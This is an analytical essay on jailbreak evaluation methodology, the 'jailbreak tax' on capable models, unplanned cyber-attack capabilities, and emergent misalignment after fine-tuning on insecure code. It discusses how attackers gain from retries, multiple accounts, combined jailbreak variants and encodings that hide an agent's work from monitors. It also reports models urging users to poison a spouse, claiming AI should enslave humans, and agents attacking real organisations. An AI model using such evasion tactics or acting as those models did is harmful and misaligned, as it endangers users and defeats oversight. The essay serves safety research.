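In July 2026, FAR.AI tried 1,500 attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol and found no universal jailbreak. AISI had found one in every round of its testing before the model's launch that month. Both results may be correct, because a bypass rate depends on which requests the testers chose, how many tries they allowed, what they counted as success and who judged the answers. It also depends on how much access they had and whether they attacked the finished product or only the underlying model.

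### What a success rate measures

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate the same quantity and each estimates it accurately. Many published comparisons use rates that estimate different quantities, which is like comparing one drug's two-year survival rate with another's three-year rate.

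Poorly chosen requests can make a model look more dangerous than it is. Chu and colleagues used 160 supposedly harmful questions in a large comparison of jailbreaks, and the models answered between 31% and 52% of them without a jailbreak. One question asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten questions about political activities and found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in only one case.

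FAR.AI's requests are a more reliable test. When Timm and colleagues made the requests directly, every model refused almost all of them, even in chemistry and explosives, where FAR.AI's experts disagreed most.

A test of the model without its safeguards can also give a very different result from a test of the product. For example, the original safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol cut the success rate of OpenAI's best automated attack from 83.0% to 10.0%.

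Differences in model settings also make bypass rates harder to compare. FAR.AI ran Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at their highest reasoning level from the start, but first screened Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium level. Fable 5 and Sol still did best, although the lower level probably put them at a slight disadvantage.

### Repeated tries

Suppose an attack has a 2% chance of working each time somebody tries it. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

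1 − (1 − 0.02)<sup>*n*</sup>

If an attack succeeds on 2% of tries and the tries are independent, it has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 tries. Researchers would therefore report a success rate of 2% for this attack if they allowed one try per request, and about 64% if they allowed 50.

Huang and colleagues reported that their attack succeeded on 89% of requests and an established rival on 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues found a mismatch in this comparison. The new attack collected 392 answers to each request and submitted the most promising one for judgement, while the rival collected only one.

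Repeating a question can work about as well as using a sophisticated jailbreak, at least on older models. Chouldechova and colleagues asked a small version of Llama 2 each of the 160 questions from Chu and colleagues' study 50 times, without a jailbreak. The model answered 83% of the questions at least once. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in Chu and colleagues' study scored 88% on Llama 2, though with a different judge.

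The number of tries can also change which attack looks stronger. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared an attack that rewrites the request with one that hides it in layers of fiction. The rewriting attack's bypass rate was 32 percentage points higher when it was allowed up to 25 answers and the fiction attack only one. When each was allowed up to five, it was 50 points lower. The researchers also cut the number of separate searches the rewriting attack ran, so the limit on answers may not explain the whole reversal.

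Real tries are not independent, so the formula can be badly wrong in either direction. An average of 2% could mean that a model always answers two requests in a hundred and never answers the other 98. Fifty tries at each request would then still succeed for only 2% of requests. But an attacker who learns from each refusal may have a better chance on the tenth try than on the first.

Account bans limit the number of attempts. If a developer closed the account after ten attempts, the attacker's chance of success in the example would fall from 64% to about 18%, and getting back to 64% would take five accounts. An attack success rate doesn't show how many accounts an attacker would have lost.

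A per-turn bypass rate can overstate the chance of completing a long task, because the attack has to keep working. OpenAI expects that serious help with a cyberattack would take dozens to hundreds of turns. If the turns are independent, an attack that gets past the safeguards on 90% of them has only a 0.5% chance (0.9<sup>50</sup>) of getting through 50 turns without a block. The attacker could retry the blocked turns, but each block gives the developer another warning. This is why OpenAI worries more about universal jailbreaks than about ones that work on a single task.

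Most attacks also come in several versions, and researchers often report only the best. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) compares the best version's success rate with the share of requests that at least one version unlocked. Counting every version raised the rate by 18 to 33 percentage points. FAR.AI's count of universal jailbreaks similarly leaves out what several versions can unlock together. If three versions each unlocked a different third of the requests in a domain, none would count as universal, but an attacker who tried all three would get every answer.

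### Who decides that an attack worked?

Experts are too slow and expensive to read thousands of answers, so most researchers use an automated judge, usually another language model. Nguyen and colleagues tested how much the choice of judge matters by scoring translation attacks on three small models with two judges. One counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success and gave a success rate of 96.0%. The other checked whether the answer was specific and convincing, and gave 2.7%. The researchers also read 50 of one model's answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

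*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six common judges with human verdicts on two sets of answers. The best judge, JADES, matched the human verdicts on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second. The second result is more convincing because the developers of JADES built the first set.

A judge can agree with people on most answers and still be wrong about many of those it counts as successes. The judge from JailbreakBench, a popular test, agreed with people on 85.5% of the second set, but only 64.7% of the answers it counted as successes really were. Only 73 of the 330 answers were real successes, so a modest error rate among the many failures produced many false successes.

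Repeated attempts make false successes more likely. If a judge wrongly passes 2.3% of failed answers and its errors are independent, it has about a 90% chance of passing at least one of 100 failed answers to the same request (1 − 0.977<sup>100</sup>). Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, 100 times each, in their original wording. A judge that looked for refusal phrases counted all 50 requests as successes, while a stricter judge counted 25.

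A judge can also accept an answer that looks expert but is wrong. In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) collected 154 answers that models had deliberately tried to get wrong while sounding helpful. The JADES judge accepted 79.2% of them. Wu and colleagues' own judge, which checks each step against web sources, accepted 42.2%. They did not confirm that every answer was wrong, so the judges may have been right to accept some of them. They also re-examined a sample of answers that earlier judges had counted as successes, and rejected between 22.1% and 51.0% of them on three of four public benchmarks. FAR.AI's judge did not check accuracy.

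### How judge error affects FAR.AI's 75% threshold

FAR.AI's judge mostly erred by missing real jailbreaks. On the 600 answers that people also checked, it agreed with them on 89.0%. It counted 2.3% of the failed jailbreaks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones.

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of such errors. If *t* is the true success rate, *m* the share of successes that the judge misses and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly passes, then on average

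measured rate = *t*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *t*)*f*

If the judge's errors are spread evenly, a technique that really works on 90% of requests will score about 69% (0.9 × 0.764 + 0.1 × 0.023). That is below FAR.AI's 75% threshold, so the technique would probably not count as universal. It would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75% on average.

The problem is worst in biology, where the judge missed 33% of real successes and never counted a failure as a success. A perfect biology jailbreak would therefore score only about 67% on average. In cyber, where the judge missed 11.4% of successes, a perfect jailbreak would score about 89%. FAR.AI found no universal biology jailbreak for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, but their biology safeguards may look stronger than they are because the judge missed some successes.

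However, ten of the expert's attacks passed the threshold in biology against the older Grok 4.3, so the limit is not strict. The biology figure comes from only 60 real successes, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 46%. The misses may also cluster on certain requests or techniques. For Grok and Gemini, FAR.AI deliberately chose a sample in which the judge had passed about half of the answers. The miss rate could differ for a technique that nearly always works.

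Judge error distorts a comparison most when it differs between models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true bypass rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. But the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, so one scores 60% and the other 46%.

FAR.AI's judge missed 23.0% of successes for Grok 4.3 and 24.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the bypass rates for those two models are fairly comparable. The miss rate for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models is unknown because human labellers read 200 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and, after a second review, found no real successes.

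### What finding nothing proves

If a random sample of *n* variants from a pool includes no universal jailbreak, then universal jailbreaks make up less than about 3/*n* of the pool, with 95% confidence (the "rule of three"). For the 1,000 random variants that FAR.AI tried on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, this limit is roughly 0.3%.

Even with a limit of 0.3%, the pool of more than 100 million variants could still contain more than 300,000 jailbreaks. The limit also applies only to variants that would have passed FAR.AI's test, so it doesn't count any jailbreaks that would have scored below the threshold because of the judge's mistakes.

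The same shortcut applies to the 200 answers that people read. FAR.AI chose them at random from early attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so the true success rate of those attacks was probably below 1.5%. The judge is therefore unlikely to have missed widespread failures in these two models, though a sample this small could easily omit a rare jailbreak.

None of this applies to attacks outside the pool, such as adaptive attacks, disguises that combine several transformations, or unpublished techniques. Anthropic's bug bounties give no such limit, because hours of human effort are not random draws from a defined pool. The bounties are better evidence of how much work an attack would take than of how many attacks exist.

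### Where the $14,000 figure comes from

FAR.AI published two kinds of cost estimate. The simpler one divides the money spent on random search by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The fuller one estimates what an attacker would spend to find one jailbreak and confirm that it works reliably. In outline, it is

cost = price per request × requests per candidate × candidates tried

A candidate is a variant that might be a universal jailbreak. The attacker first tries each candidate on eight requests and drops it if it fails on more than half. Confirming a candidate that passes takes 103 requests, enough to distinguish an 85% success rate from a 75% one. The estimate also goes up if the successful candidates are nearly identical, because an attacker is less likely to find a single idea with ten versions than any one of ten different ideas.

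The choice of method changes which of Grok 4.5's domains looks weakest. Cyber was the cheapest to break by the simple average, at $24. By the fuller estimate, it was the most expensive of the four domains in which FAR.AI found any universal jailbreaks, at $206, and chemistry was the cheapest, at $102. But the ranking of the four companies' models stayed the same under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried.

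No candidate succeeded against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the formula would give an infinite cost. Timm and colleagues instead used the rule of three, which allows for an average of about three universal jailbreaks per 1,000 candidates. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 334 candidates on average, or about 34,400 requests at 103 requests per candidate. FAR.AI's minimum cost of $14,200 is therefore roughly 41 cents per request.

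This calculation assumes that the attacker tests every candidate in full. An attacker who dropped nearly all of them after eight requests would need only about 2,700 requests, costing around $1,100 at the same price. Timm and colleagues give the same $14,200 minimum whether or not attackers screen their candidates, so it looks too high for those who do.

This figure is also a minimum for the average cost, and some attackers would succeed for less. If 0.3% of candidates were universal jailbreaks, an attacker would have a 26% chance of finding one among the first 100.

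### Why FAR.AI and AISI got different results

The two testers' results conflict for GPT-5.5 as well as GPT-5.6, but their tests differed in several ways at once.

| | FAR.AI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 1,500 static variants, mostly of known techniques | Attacks that experts developed against the target |
| Tasks | Chat messages, some with fixed follow-ups | Included long tasks with the model as an agent |
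| Access | Developer interface | Grey-box for GPT-5.6; not stated for GPT-5.5 |
| GPT-5.5 tested | Week of June 29 | Before the April launch |
| GPT-5.6 tested | Week of July 13 | Before the July launch |

The definition of "universal" does not explain the conflict over GPT-5.5. OpenAI says AISI's jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request it supplied, which would easily pass FAR.AI's threshold for "universal". Judge error is also an unlikely explanation, because FAR.AI's judge missed fewer successes in cyber than in any other domain, at least on the models where FAR.AI could measure this.

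The difference between chat and agentic tasks probably matters less than it seems. AISI's attack on GPT-5.5 worked on all the requests, only some of which were agentic. Long tasks are also harder for the attacker in one respect, because the jailbreak has to keep working from turn to turn.

Grey-box access probably helped AISI find jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 faster, but an attacker may not need that access to use a jailbreak somebody else has found. AISI's results are therefore good evidence that the jailbreaks existed, and weaker evidence of how quickly an outsider would find them.

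Fixes made between the tests may also have contributed, because FAR.AI tested both models after OpenAI responded to AISI's findings. Some of FAR.AI's attacks might have worked on the earlier versions, but nobody has published a test of the same attacks before and after the fixes. AISI expected further testing of GPT-5.6 to find similar jailbreaks, so the fixes probably did not remove the underlying weakness.

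The best explanation is that FAR.AI's attacks were static and AISI's were not. Static attacks tend to fail against well-protected models, but the automated attack AISI announced in February generates universal jailbreaks "against the best defended systems".

FAR.AI estimated how easily somebody could break a model by combining known techniques, while AISI tested whether skilled people could break one at all. Chouldechova and colleagues call the second use of red-teaming an existence proof. One confirmed jailbreak shows that a system is vulnerable, however many other attacks have failed, but it doesn't give a rate to compare with another company's.

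Neither test covers an attacker with little expertise who runs someone else's adaptive software against the finished product. This attacker would lack AISI's inside information but would not be limited to FAR.AI's fixed list.

### Testers' interests and unpublished results

Published success rates for new attacks are probably too high on average, because researchers have a reason to report high rates for attacks they invent, and an attack that mostly fails may never become a paper. Readers often can't correct for this. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many papers define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the code they release.

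Companies have an interest in making their safeguards look effective, and OpenAI chose which details of AISI's jailbreaks to include in its system cards. It still published some results that reflect badly on its safeguards. Because those results go against its interest, they are more credible than a claim that every problem has been fixed.

The four private organisations that tested GPT-5.6 include long-standing partners of OpenAI. These partners' experience helps them find weaknesses a newcomer would miss, but they may want to keep the relationship. AISI is a government body, but it too relies on companies for early access.

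FAR.AI promotes its own minimum standard for safeguards, and its leaderboard attracts more attention if some models fail. Before publication, it gave the companies an unredacted version of its results so they could correct factual errors. The public version leaves out details that could help an attacker, and other researchers have to request the unredacted one. This precaution is sensible, but it makes the results harder for outsiders to check.

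## How does growing capability change what a jailbreak releases?

The tricks that got past early models' safeguards often made their answers worse too. The strongest models lose much less of their ability when jailbroken. They can also decode disguised requests that weaker models can't, and some have acquired hazardous skills that their developers didn't intend to teach. Greater capability also helps the safeguards, but so far less than some people expected.

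### Early evidence of a jailbreak tax

In 2024, Souly and colleagues introduced StrongREJECT, a test that scores how specific and convincing jailbroken answers are. Many published attacks got answers that complied in form but were worse than the model's answers to harmless requests, according to a review of earlier work by Zhu and colleagues.

A year later, Nikolić and colleagues defined the jailbreak tax as the relative drop in usefulness between a jailbroken model and a version with no safety training. They tried eight attacks on Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, using questions in mathematics and biology. Prompts full of planted examples barely reduced usefulness, while attacks in which another AI model rewrites the request reduced it by over 90%. The drop may be so large because rewriting can change the question's meaning.

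These results suggested that better safeguards might protect people in two ways. Attackers would need more complicated jailbreaks to get past them, and those jailbreaks would make the model's answers worse.

### Anthropic's test of 28 jailbreaks

In May 2026, Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of whether the tax still applied to stronger models. They applied 28 jailbreaks to harmless multiple-choice questions from five science tests and compared each model's accuracy with and without the jailbreak. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level questions that take a lot of reasoning, while WMDP Bio mostly requires recall of biological facts. The other three tests cover laboratory protocols, DNA cloning and virology.

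The researchers put each question in ten different ways, for example by asking for an answer straight away or by asking the model to criticise its own first attempt. They kept the best result for each jailbreak, since a real attacker would also look for the phrasing that worked best. They measured the tax as

relative loss = 1 − (accuracy with the jailbreak ÷ accuracy without it)

On GPQA Diamond, Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model tested, answered 64.6% of questions correctly without a jailbreak and 39.1% on average with one. This is a loss of 25.5 percentage points, or 39.5% of its score without a jailbreak.

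| Model | Accuracy on GPQA Diamond without a jailbreak | Average accuracy with a jailbreak | Absolute loss (points) | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 64.6% | 39.1% | 25.5 | 39.5% |
| Sonnet 4 | 70.2% | 51.4% | 18.8 | 26.8% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2% | 56.6% | 17.6 | 23.7% |
| Opus 4.5 | 83.3% | 68.5% | 14.8 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 85.9% | 70.9% | 15.0 | 17.5% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 92.4% | 87.3% | 5.1 | 5.5% |

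"Maximum thinking" means the model reasoned for as long as its settings allowed before it answered. From the top of the table to the bottom, accuracy rose by 27.8 points without a jailbreak and by 48.2 points with one, so an attacker gained more from the improvement than an ordinary user did.

The average relative loss across all five tests was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking. Opus 4.6 lost nothing on the protocol test, and about two thirds of its loss came from the cloning test, where its accuracy fell from 97.0% to 73.2%.

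The cloning test also shows why a relative loss can mislead. Opus 4.6 lost more percentage points than Haiku 4.5 (23.8 against 17.9) but a smaller share of its accuracy (24.5% against 31.1%). An attacker cares more about the accuracy that remains, which was 73.2% for Opus 4.6 and 39.7% for Haiku 4.5. On all five tests, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking did better than Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak.

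### Why some jailbreaks cost more than others

On average across all the models, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on WMDP Bio. Zhu and colleagues suggest that working out a complicated jailbreak uses some of the capacity a model needs for reasoning, and that small mistakes then accumulate from step to step. They did not test this explanation, and five tests are too few to establish the pattern. But the explanation fits an earlier finding by Guo and colleagues, whose models could translate a cipher accurately but reasoned badly when they had to write their reasoning in it.

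Models tended to lose more accuracy when a jailbreak added more text to the question, but the strangeness of that text made no measurable difference.

The average tax is less reassuring than it looks because most of the 28 jailbreaks no longer get past Anthropic's classifiers. The researchers sent 25 harmful biology requests through each jailbreak to three protected models. Some complex ciphers got past the classifier on 52 to 92% of requests but reduced the models' accuracy by roughly a third. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated attack that AISI published in February 2026, got past it on 92 to 100% of requests and reduced accuracy by less than 5%. This attack leaves the question readable, so the model probably has little to decode. The versions that got past the classifier most often did not make the answers any worse than the other versions did.

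So the hope that stronger attacks would spoil their own results fails for the strongest attack in the study.

### A heavier loss on long tasks

Zhu and colleagues also tried nine jailbreaks on an AI agent that used software tools to do biology research tasks. The agent ran on a version of Opus 4.6 that Anthropic had trained to help without refusing. It scored 58.6% without a jailbreak and lost an average of 40% of that score with one. The same model lost 8 to 15% on the question-and-answer tests. The agent's losses ranged from 1.7% for one simple cipher to 75.6% for a jailbreak built on planted examples.

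Zhu and colleagues call this result preliminary. When they gave the agent an encoded task, it decoded the instructions once and then worked in plain text, which an outside monitor could have read and blocked. They therefore told the agent to keep its work encoded. It did so in only 27.5 to 76.5% of its turns, depending on the cipher, and the 40% figure partly reflects the agent's difficulty with encoding. Boundary Point Jailbreaking also reduced performance far more here than in the other tests, but they attribute this to how they adapted it.

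By contrast, OpenAI's best automated attack on GPT-5.6 Sol lowered the model's score on long cybersecurity tasks by less than 1% when blocking was switched off. Jailbreaking evidently doesn't always make a model much worse at long tasks, at least when the attacker has used enough computing power to find a good jailbreak.

### How far do the results carry over?

Multiple-choice questions are an imperfect substitute for the help an attacker wants. A model can get about 25% on GPQA Diamond by guessing, because each question has four options. Subtracting 25 percentage points from every score raises Haiku 4.5's relative loss from 39.5% to 64%, but raises that of Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking only from 5.5% to 8%. Guessing therefore hides part of the loss in weak models, and the real difference between the two models' losses may be larger than the published figures suggest.

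Multiple-choice tests could also understate how much capability strong models lose when jailbroken. One wrong step can ruin a long set of laboratory instructions, and picking the right option from a list doesn't show that a model could write every step correctly. The researchers also chose the best of ten phrasings by checking the answers, which an attacker who doesn't know the subject could not do.

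The study covered only Claude models, but the UK AI Security Institute's universal jailbreaks and FAR.AI's attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro also reduced accuracy very little. A large reduction would have made Anthropic's safeguards easier to defend, which makes its finding of a small one more credible.

Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers stop relying on the jailbreak tax when arguing that a model is safe to release. They would let developers assume a loss of ability only where somebody has measured it for that particular model, jailbreak and task. That seems right, and the case for it has probably become stronger since May, because they expected later models to keep even more of their ability when jailbroken.

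### New skills open new ways in

A disguised request can work only if the model sees through the disguise. The result depends on how much the model can do.

1. A weak model can't read the encoded request. It can't be tricked into helping, and it couldn't help anyway.
2. A somewhat stronger model can decode the request but struggles to reason about it, so it may comply with a poor answer.
3. A strong model can decode the request and answer it well.

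The same jailbreak can therefore fail on one model and succeed on its successor. Zhu and colleagues found that three Claude models' success at decoding encoded questions correlated closely with answering them correctly (a correlation of 0.79). Jailbreaks without a cipher, such as role-play, already reduced Sonnet 4's accuracy by less than 10%. The accuracy loss from complex ciphers shrank more slowly as the models improved.

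Testers should therefore record why an attack failed. If the model understood the request and refused, the safeguard worked. If the model was confused, the result gives no reason to expect the next model to be safe.

*Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* (2024) points out that stronger models know more languages and encodings, and are better at learning complex or harmful behaviour from examples in a prompt. Longer context windows made learning from examples easier to exploit. Developers can't simply remove these skills, because people also use them to translate documents or to show a model the format they want.

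The UK AI Security Institute warns that a developer can also create an opening for jailbreaks by improving a model without improving its monitor, because the model may then understand languages or encodings that the monitor can't read.

Some jailbreaks are limited for now because models don't follow instructions reliably. Anthropic's agent kept slipping back into plain text, where a monitor could have caught it. An agent that followed instructions more reliably would be more useful to everyone, including an attacker who wanted it to keep its text disguised.

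### Hazardous skills that nobody set out to teach

A jailbreak can also become more dangerous because the model behind the safeguards has learned something new. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that turned out to be exceptionally good at attacking software. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) say that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for this, and that the skill followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently.

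Anthropic's models quickly became better at exploiting software flaws. In March, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 was much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Opus 4.6 had turned flaws it found in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find serious flaws overnight and had a complete exploit the next morning.

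An unplanned capability can still be foreseeable. Finding a flaw, fixing it and exploiting it all require a close understanding of code, so a company that trains a model to program should expect it to gain some skill at hacking. It is harder to predict how much skill will appear, and when.

Later models repeated the pattern. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the institute's hardest simulated network, which has stronger security controls than its earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never solved it, but GPT-6 Astra, released in September, solved it in every completed run. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the result is an upper bound on what a jailbreak could release. An attacker who completely bypassed Astra's safeguards would gain an ability that they could not have got from GPT-5.6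 Sol in the same way.

### Safeguards written before the skill appears

Developers usually write the rules for a classifier before they know everything the model can do. Rules based on the type of request can still cover a new skill. For example, a ban on writing ransomware applies however good the model is at it. But developers also use capability tests to decide how strict a safeguard should be, and they may leave a type of request unblocked because the model seems too weak to be dangerous.

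Such tests can underestimate a model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says the institute limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task in one set of cyber tests so that it can compare results over time. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that the institute can't calculate how long a task they can handle. It allows up to 100 million tokens on its simulated networks, and the models would probably do better with more. An attacker with money to spend could give a jailbroken model more tokens than the developer's testers did.

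A model can also improve after its first test. AISI tested a later version of Mythos Preview on two simulated networks. It completed a 32-step attack on the first network in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier version. It also completed the attack on the second network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. A developer that tested only the earlier version would have set its safeguards for a weaker model than it now had.

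Removing an unplanned skill is hard if it comes from the same general ability that makes the model useful, as Moonshot's filtering of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data showed. Limiting access works better here because the developer doesn't have to know exactly which skills the model has. Anthropic, for example, first released Mythos Preview only to selected industry partners and open-source developers, who could use it to find and fix flaws.

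### Is emergence real, or an effect of the measurement?

Some researchers argue that new skills seem to appear suddenly only because of how people measure them. Scores on a test that gives credit only for a perfect result can stay near zero while a model steadily improves, and then rise sharply.

A modest improvement at each step of an attack can look like a sudden leap in the final result. Suppose an attack has 32 independent steps and a model must get every one right. If the model succeeds at each step with probability *p*, it completes the attack with probability *p*<sup>32</sup>. A model that is right 90% of the time at each step would complete the attack in about 3% of attempts. At 95% it would complete about 19%, and at 99% about 72%.

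Results from a real 32-step test look similar. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole simulated network, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. Measured by full takeovers, the ability had just appeared. But the average number of steps completed had risen only to 22, from 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6.

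Anthropic's own test results are similarly mixed. Carlini and colleagues had models look for crashes in open-source software and graded each crash from tier 1, the mildest, to tier 5, where the attacker takes full control of what the program does. Opus 4.6 reached the two lowest tiers roughly 250 to 275 times and never reached tier 5. Mythos Preview reached the two lowest tiers 595 times and tier 5 ten times.

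People who think emergence is real can reply that the final result is often what matters. Software under an attacker's control is a much more serious problem for its owner than software that has crashed. When a model goes from completing no attacks to completing a few, the danger has really increased, even if the model's underlying skill grew smoothly.

The dispute matters mainly for forecasting. If skills grow smoothly beneath apparent jumps, developers should be able to foresee a dangerous one by using a measure that captures gradual progress. AISI tries to do this by estimating the length of cyber task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, which would almost triple it in a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which would increase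 the length almost sixfold in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

A gradual measure therefore gave a useful warning about the direction of progress but underestimated its speed. Both models also completed nearly all of AISI's longest tasks, so the test could no longer measure how much more they could do.

The problem for safeguards is much the same whichever side is right. A skill can grow gradually and still be unplanned, and a developer that checks only for complete success may notice it late.

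### Does capability also help the defence?

In AISI's data, models' GPQA scores accounted for only about 10% of the differences in their resistance to jailbreaks (an R² of 0.097, or a correlation of about 0.31). This is weak support for an expectation Davies recalls, that smarter models would understand their situation too well for anyone to get them to say harmful things.

Capability could still affect resistance more than this correlation suggests, because a smarter model may be better at recognising tricks but also open to more of them, and these effects may partly cancel out. GPQA is also a narrow measure, as Davies acknowledges. But the companies with the most capable models often have the most money for safeguards, which should make the link look stronger than it is. A correlation this weak therefore suggests that capability alone doesn't protect a model much. Timm and colleagues also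 found wide differences between four leading companies' flagship models, which supports that reading.

Letting a model reason for longer seems to help more. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested this at OpenAI with two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They gave the models more computing power for reasoning, without training them against the attacks or telling them what kind to expect. The models became better at resisting a variety of attacks, and in many cases the success rate fell towards zero, but in some important cases extra reasoning did not help. Because the researchers changed only the amount of reasoning, this is better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison between different companies' models.

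More reasoning also helps an attacker whose jailbreak succeeds. On GPQA Diamond, switching Opus 4.6 to maximum thinking raised its average jailbroken accuracy from 70.9% to 87.3%. If reasoning also reduced the bypass rate by about 19%, the attacker would get as many correct answers as before. A larger reduction would leave the attacker worse off. But on a task the model can't do at all without long reasoning, the gain in accuracy could outweigh the drop in the bypass rate.

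The benefit of longer reasoning also depends on who can read it. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu and Xiang, 2025) found that smaller open-weight models also became more robust when they reasoned for longer. But when attackers could see the reasoning, more of it consistently made the models less robust. One likely cause is that longer reasoning has more places where harmful content can appear, even if the model's final answer is a refusal. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can read its reasoning. A company can hide its model's reasoning from users, although Wu and Xiang warn that attackers can sometimes extract it.

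In cybersecurity, capable models can also make a successful jailbreak less useful by helping defenders fix flaws before attackers exploit them. Carlini and colleagues compare these models to fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of random inputs to make it crash. Fuzzers became a standard tool for defenders, though people once feared they would mainly help attackers. Carlini and colleagues expect the same of AI in the long run, but attackers could have the advantage at first. When they wrote in April, over 99% of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched.

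## Can emergent behaviour release dangerous capability without a jailbreak?

A jailbreak is a deliberate attempt to get past a model's safeguards, but models have also done harmful things when nobody made such an attempt. Training on a narrow task has made some models malicious on unrelated subjects. Training in reasoning has led others to justify harmful requests in their reasoning and then answer them, and agents working on a hacking exercise have attacked real organisations. Such behaviour releases a dangerous capability only if the model gives expert help, or carries out a skilled attack, that its safeguards should have prevented.

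### A model trained to write insecure code

Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a non-profit research group, discovered emergent misalignment by accident, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. When they asked the resulting model to rate its own alignment, it gave itself 40 out of 100. They then asked it for a napalm recipe, and it refused.

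When asked innocent questions, the model said that AI should enslave humans and suggested expired medication to somebody who was bored. It gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% on a larger set. GPT-4o almost never did this without the extra training.

Owain Evans, who leads Truthful AI, described two control experiments in a talk. A model trained on secure code showed no misalignment. Another model, trained on examples in which users asked for insecure code and gave a reason for wanting it, showed almost none, as Evans reports in *Emergent Misalignment*. So training on flawed code isn't enough to cause misalignment. The effect seems to depend on the assistant in the original examples secretly harming a user who trusted it.

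### Misaligned models still refuse most harmful requests

To check whether they had simply jailbroken the model, Betley's team also fine-tuned another model to accept harmful requests. According to yongzx, in *"Emergent misalignment" vs "Jailbroken models"*, 98% of its training data was harmless answers, and in the other 2% the assistant complied with a harmful request. The two models behaved quite differently.

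| Model | Asked an innocent question | Asked for something harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | Almost always answers normally | Usually refuses |
| Trained on insecure code | Sometimes gives a malicious answer | Mostly refuses |
| Trained to accept harmful requests | Almost always answers normally | Refuses much less often |

The insecure-code model also did worse than the jailbroken one on tests of deception and truthfulness, according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*.

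*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) provides further evidence that malice and willingness to help with harmful requests are separate traits. The OpenAI researchers tested a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained never to refuse a request. It scored 7% on their misalignment test because it behaved badly in a few narrow areas, but it was not malicious in general. When they fine-tuned it on bad advice, it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version did after the same training.

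Someone seeking help with a weapon would therefore get more from the jailbroken model than from the malicious one. The harmful advice that a misaligned model volunteers also tends to need no expertise. Quanta Magazine reports that the insecure-code model told a user who was tired of her husband to bake him muffins laced with antifreeze. Following such advice could seriously harm someone, but it gives the user no new skill.

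### Do the refusals hold for weapons?

A model that mostly refuses still answers sometimes, so it matters how much more often it answers after the change. The most detailed measurements come from Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, then tested for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including help with CBRN weapons. They left out test questions from the same field as the training data, so that a model trained on bad medical advice would not count as emergently misaligned for giving more of it.

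For each behaviour, they calculated

shift = (rate after training − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model now behaves badly every time. If a model originally gave hazardous answers to 10% of CBRN requests, a shift of 0.176, the largest average among the eight models, would raise that to about 26% (0.1 + 0.176 × 0.9).

CBRN had the smallest shift of the eight behaviours, with an average of about 0.05 across the models. The average was about 0.43 for deception and 0.17 for other dangerous content. For two of the models, the CBRN shift was zero to three decimal places.

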